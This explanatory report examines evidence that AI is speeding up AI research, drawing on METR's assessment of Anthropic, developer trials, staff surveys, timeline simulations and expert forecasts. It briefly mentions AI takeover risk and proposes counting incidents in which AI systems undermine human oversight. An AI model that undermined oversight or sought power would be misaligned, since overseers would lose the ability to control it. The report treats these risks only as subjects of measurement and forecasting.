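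METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI contributed 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025.

People still did the most important parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to them on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is important for a forecast, but Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, along with estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and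 forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because this information could help other developers move faster.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and was free to disclose that there were redactions. It says that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine the evidence. The published benchmark fit is therefore only part of the case, and readers have to take the rest on trust. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

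### Other explanations for the faster pace

nostalgebraist suggests that METR may have measured an older kind of speed-up that reached Anthropic late. The industry's break in 2024, an acceleration of 90% according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, came with OpenAI's reasoning models, while Anthropic's own break came in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because agents were not yet good enough. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, the second break might not need agents to explain it either.

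This would also help explain the figure of 1.4. Most of METR's baseline period falls after the industry's break in 2024, so a comparison that includes all developers starts from an already faster pace.

METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out this explanation, since a company can change what it trains models to do without buying chips any faster. METR may have had evidence against it, but readers can't tell. One Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but the company redacted that explanation. More data would help distinguish the two accounts, because a new training method would raise the slope once, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep raising it.

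The evidence from individual models is mixed too. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic staff began using in early 2026, scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could show a jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models makes that interpretation harder to defend, and it raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

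However, the extra models add less information than you would expect from their number. dprkay points out that two of them share dates with public models and are probably other versions of those models. When dprkay allowed for a delay, with a jump at Mythos and a new slope starting ten weeks after staff received an early version, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

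Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned it, one as the biggest factor. If the number of capable researchers grows by half or more each year, as dprkay guesses, some acceleration could occur without any help from AI.

### Controlled trials and staff surveys

A randomised trial can isolate the effect of AI on individual tasks. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to work on real tasks and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

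METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and the raw results showed some speed-up. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the new data unreliable because more developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Suppose AI cuts the time per task by 50% for half of all developers and by 10% for the rest. The average reduction is 30%, but if everyone in the first group refuses, the measured reduction is only 10%. This problem is likely to get worse as AI improves.

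METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Becker and colleagues think developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regard their data as very weak evidence of how much more. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how much AI speeds up individual tasks, not how much it speeds up AI research as a whole.

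Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the early trial shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By Greenblatt's formula, four times as much labour would make overall progress 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic judged that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling, so it evidently discounted the survey result.

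Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question it asked and how long people spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, gave a lower outside estimate of about 1.6 times for the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

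Survey estimates of how much AI helps can differ considerably depending on whether the question asks about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This may be because people use some of the extra speed on work that matters less.

METR criticised an Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from the models of that time was very low. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

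### Agent use at OpenAI

According to figures OpenAI published in November, its researchers' use of tokens had grown about tenfold since July (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*). Code per contributor had also risen steeply, and a naive reading would suggest an eightfold gain in productivity. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this plateau as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should speed up research at OpenAI too.

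A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, because running experiments takes much more compute than generating code. If that is the cause, the figures are a direct sign of a bottleneck. They do not show that progress had levelled off, because researchers might choose better experiments or run larger ones, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling unusually fast in 2026.

Cost may also limit the growth of token use. According to dprkay, heavy users at OpenAI (the 90th percentile) reached $7,500 worth of tokens a day in August, after their use had doubled in about five weeks. Even if those tokens cost the company a tenth of that, spending could double only a few more times before it became hard to sustain.

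### Indicators that companies could report

Researchers have proposed several measures that companies could report regularly. One is the breakdown of research spending mentioned earlier. The share that goes on chips should rise as AI replaces human labour, but it would also rise if companies ran larger experiments.

Another useful measurement is how researchers divide their time. In Kwa's model, this would show how well code can make up for a shortage of other work. If Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their time coding, the simple formula is about right. If that share has fallen sharply, other work has become the bottleneck. Time spent reviewing AI's work would be especially useful to measure, because AI can write code faster than people can read it.

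Success rates on real work measure more directly what AI can take over. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks may have changed, so a fixed set of tasks checked by humans would be a better indicator. Another proposal is to count incidents in which AI systems undermine human oversight. This would help show whether companies can still control the research they hand over to AI, though it would not measure progress.

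### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, with automation of research as a plausible cause. The threshold can be met even if AI doesn't do all of the research and the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. There, Anthropic estimated a speedup factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

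On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed of current models.

METR's main estimate at the time was slightly below 2, with an interval extending well to either side. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, but METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, which METR considers possible, the estimate overstates the acceleration. It was therefore debatable whether a doubling had been observed, but Cotra already thought that METR's findings met the policy's conditions.

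If an expectation counts, a company can act before the data are conclusive, which is valuable if progress is speeding up. But outsiders will find the decision harder to check, because the decision then depends on forecasts that Anthropic does not publish.

The threshold excludes growth in compute, which determines much of the overall pace. Kwa calculates that research labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to produce a doubling, which would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. If AI raised labour by that much over two years while compute grew eightfold, the combined research input would be 5.1 times as large as at the start, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a factor of 2.

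### What the speed-up says about r

A speed-up of 1.9 means that research is producing more, but it is not enough to establish whether r, the returns ratio, is above 1. In the feedback equation, the percentage growth rate is E^λ/A^β, so AI can increase growth by raising the research effort E, whatever the value of r. Similarly, a pile far below critical size, with a k of only 0.47, multiplies neutrons 1.9-fold.

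Progress can speed up or slow down after the same measured speedup, depending on β. Suppose the pace of progress is now 1.9 times the old one, AI then takes over all the research, and λ is 1. If β is 0.7, r is 1.43, and the pace rises to 2.3 times the old one after software quality doubles and to 2.9 after it doubles again. If β is 1.4, r is 0.71, and the pace falls to 1.4 after the first doubling and 1.1 after the second.

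To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much research effort has grown, including the work AI does, and how much the software has improved as a result. The index doesn't measure either directly. Its points measure performance on well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how many points a model must gain to double its contribution to research. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation. Growth in compute would distort the estimate, as it may distort published estimates.

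METR's assessment still makes it less likely that human bottlenecks cancel out nearly all the gains from faster coding. If AI does cause most of the acceleration, current models are already useful enough to change the overall pace, even though people still do the most important work. The assessment doesn't show whether the gains will keep growing once the easily automated tasks run out.

Repeated measurements at the same company would be more informative than a single ratio. In April, Anthropic put AI's effect "well short of" a doubling. Its later estimates of the change in pace included one of at least 1.5 and another of about 1.7, and METR then arrived at 1.9. Although these figures rise, they involve different models and don't all measure the same thing, so they don't support the kind of extrapolation Fermi made from readings taken with the same foil.

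## Simulation models and expert forecasts

None of the measurements described so far gives a date for the threshold, so forecasters have to combine them. Some build a simulation of AI research, and others ask experts to weigh the evidence. Forecasters using either approach mostly expected slower progress than occurred in 2026. The best-known simulation implied a less than 4% chance of the speed-up that METR's findings suggested less than three months later.

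### How a timelines simulation works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates a leading AI company. It tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of compute and the efficiency of the methods in one number. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute is four times as large.

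The simulation starts from today's effective compute and moves forward in time. At each point, a formula converts effective compute into the share of coding that AI can do and into "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets the company run experiments sooner, although a shortage of compute limits the gain. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The resulting research improves the software, but new ideas get harder to find. Better software and more chips then raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

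The model outputs dates for several milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. A superhuman AI researcher makes the human researchers unnecessary too. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. After the second milestone, improvements in research taste alone can accelerate progress if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, much as in the feedback equation. In some runs superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

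Data determine only some of the inputs, and the rest are guesses. The program therefore draws each input at random from a plausible range, runs the simulation, records the date of each milestone and starts again with new draws. After many runs, the share that reached a milestone by 2030 is the forecast probability of reaching it by then. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation.

### Which assumptions move the date

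A simpler calculation with three inputs gives similar dates for the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) assumes that the speed-up AI gives to coding, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

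The table changes one input at a time, using other values that the update mentions.

| Assumption changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present speed-up is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The largest differences come from estimates of how much AI helps programmers today. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which is based on a METR trial. Measuring how much AI helps them now would therefore improve this forecast more than defining the goal better.

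A simulation turns such differences into probabilities by drawing its inputs at random. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 3.5, 5 or 7 months and the present speed-up is equally likely to be 1.3, 2 or 3. The nine combinations give waits for an automated coder that range from 11 to 42 months, with a median of 21. Three of the nine waits are shorter than 18 months, so the forecast would be a one-in-three chance of an automated coder within that time.

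The main simulation originally relied on METR's time horizon. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the horizon's estimated doubling time had fallen from 5.5 months to four. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and grows exponentially, the first change brings the date forward by about 18 months and the second by another six.

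The form of the model can matter even more than its inputs. With median inputs, the team's earlier model predicted that coding would be automated in 2027 or 2028, while the model that replaced it in December 2025 predicted 2032. Most of the difference came from a new way of modelling how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. According to the AI Futures Project, such changes to the model had moved its forecasts more than new data had.

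The forecasters also adjust the model's output by judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the median forecast for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Lifland's final range ran from mid-2027 at the 10th percentile to 2085 at the 90th.

By August the team was using three starting points: time horizons, the coding speed-up and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. But he had supplied the guesses for all three, and they fed into the same simulation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

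### The revision of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They moved their dates much earlier, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

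They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, and then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the full simulation in which AI's speed-up matched METR's findings. The median date in those runs is February 2027.

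That last date deserves little weight. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A simulation that makes the observed result so unlikely may have the wrong structure, and selecting the few runs that match doesn't correct that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. Some of the other methods also depend on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3.

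Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the last step of the forecast. METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research. Most people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept that AI research may be automated soon, but think AI will then run short of data from other fields. METR's report contains nothing that should change their minds. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity.

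### How the predictions in AI 2027 turned out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later because they gave some probability to much later dates. The scenario's many dated predictions make it unusually easy to check.

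| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The largest AI company's yearly revenue is $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion at Anthropic |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
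| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | Not achieved, in the forecasters' judgement |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the scenario's first 21 months would take 32, so events it places in January 2027 would happen around the end of that year. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and by August they put it between 70% and 90%.

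The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up of AI research, which matters most for the feedback loop, was only 17% of what they had predicted. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the story. That change reflects both real acceleration and better measurement, because the February figure was largely a guess.

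The scenario has therefore predicted the speed of progress well so far, but has poorly predicted how governments and the public would react. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same pattern in a forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of its technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would reason in writing and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. The predicted date for the central claim of *AI 2027*, a rapid takeoff once coding is fully automated, has not yet arrived.

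### Scoring a forecast

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War, which led him to wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). One way to test expertise is to score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

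AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, 2.3%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% (specialists) | 0.84 | 0.007 |
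| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

A single bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. It takes about 200 independent questions to distinguish such a forecaster from one whose "20%" events happen 30% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. The critical threshold is only one question. If it arrives in 2028, a forecaster who gave that a 10% chance will score worse than one who gave it 50%, but 10% could still have been the correct probability.

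Forecasters' calibration on other questions helps somewhat in judging their forecasts about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Predicted probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An unprecedented acceleration in AI is even less like the ordinary questions on which forecasters build their records.

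### What panels, interviews and markets report

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. The question defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

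The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median year gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and including the condition moves the overall median to the late 2050s.

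The median forecast also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the question named a year and asked for a probability, or named a probability and asked for a year. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error, since corrected by the institute, that arose because one question asked panellists to predict other people's views. The AGI question similarly depends on the panel's views, and AGI might exist for some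 time before most of the panel agreed that it did.

Interviews are harder to score than surveys, but they let people explain their reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading companies.

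The sample limits what these numbers mean. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and interviewed the 14% who accepted. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also combines exponential growth with growth in which each round is faster than the last, although the two are different. Participants in a July 2025 workshop were similarly split. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that automated AI research could cause a major strategic surprise, but that experts disagree about how likely this is.

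Forecasting sites collect judgements continuously. On Metaculus people enter probabilities, and on Manifold they trade shares with play money. In late 2025, combined forecasts from questions on both sites gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, two decades earlier than the panel's median.

Real-money markets have a problem with distant events. A share that pays $1 if an event happens should cost about 50 cents if the event has a 50% chance. But if the payout is nine years away and money earns 4% a year elsewhere, the share is worth only 35 cents. People who expect AI to take over also have no reason to bet on it, because they couldn't spend the winnings.

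### Forecasts of different events

Many people published new forecasts after METR's report, and they seemed to disagree partly because they were predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things a "timeline" can measure: the time until AI has a particular ability, affects the physical world, takes over AI research, can no longer be stopped by human decisions, is visibly in charge, or has killed everyone.

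Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. In a podcast the same month, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Christiano said that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months. A takeover forecast depends on whether AI systems would seek power and whether people could stop them, as well as on how fast AI improves.

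| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
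| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

Several of these forecasts could be right together. For example, AI might take over AI research in 2027 and still need decades to outperform good professionals in every office job at a reasonable cost. None of the six events is the critical threshold itself, which need not coincide with full automation of research.

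### The record of earlier forecasts

Long-range forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and later changed this to 2040. In 2020 Cotra estimated a median of 2050, based on the compute needed to train something like a human brain. Davidson's later model gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

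Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The clearest failure was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which AI agents had found. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86.

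The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar forecasting error. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

These misses are not all independent, because several came from underestimating how much better reasoning models would improve results in both mathematics and programming. Forecasters overestimated progress on the more routine SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. Most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total employment or economic output by now. The record supports earlier dates more strongly for tasks with checkable answers than for AI progress in general.

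### Whether forecasters revise in time

A forecaster who knows whether next month's evidence will raise or lower a forecast should adjust it now. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance and is waiting for a report that has a one-in-four chance of raising this to 60%. If the report doesn't raise it, the forecast should fall to 20%, because the probability-weighted average of the possible new forecasts must equal the present one. Good forecasts therefore change often, but not in a predictable direction.

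On this test the AI Futures Project does fairly well until 2026. Its new model moved the dates later in December 2025, and other forecasters had also moved to later dates that year. After the release of GPT-5, for instance, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trends. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times in a row, in April, August and November. Three moves are too few to prove a bias, but they suggest that the forecasters were following the evidence.

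Mowshowitz makes this criticism, arguing that much of the November revision should have come months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their pace of development. Forecasters can reply that company statements are self-interested, and that METR's assessment was the first by outsiders with access to internal data.

The expert panel was also slow to revise its forecasts. When its spring survey began, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel rated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and 74% of those who answered twice changed their rating by at most one point.

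The AI Futures Project expects another year of evidence to narrow its forecast range on average, but says slow progress could widen it, because the remaining probability would be spread over many later years.

### Making judgements testable before the threshold

Forecasters can be tested earlier if they also predict intermediate signs. Suppose one forecaster gives self-sustaining acceleration by 2030 a 40% chance and another gives it 10%. They agree that a certain sign has an 80% chance of appearing next year if the acceleration is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The first forecaster must then give the sign a 44% chance and the second 26%, and next year they can score those forecasts. If the sign appears, their forecasts of acceleration should rise to 73% and 31%. If it doesn't, they should fall to 14% and 3%. These revisions follow from probabilities the forecasters stated in advance,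 so anyone can check whether they make them.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports forecasts from eight experts and ten superforecasters. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would reach that ability in time.

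Both groups thought superhuman scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would tell them little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The groups also disagreed widely about how a threefold acceleration would affect society if it happened. With only 18 participants, the medians could easily shift, but the method shows which evidence would be worth collecting.

AI systems could make it practical to ask many more such questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but not by a statistically significant margin. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that the AI systems have succeeded on traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to conditional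 ones.

Conditional forecasts can be scored only if the condition is met. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a pause, perhaps one that the forecasts helped to bring about, would leave them untested. Scoring a forecast also requires outsiders to see whether a predicted sign has appeared. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to use AI that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies did keep these systems internal, outsiders could learn what the systems can do only if the companies published that information or let outside evaluators test them.
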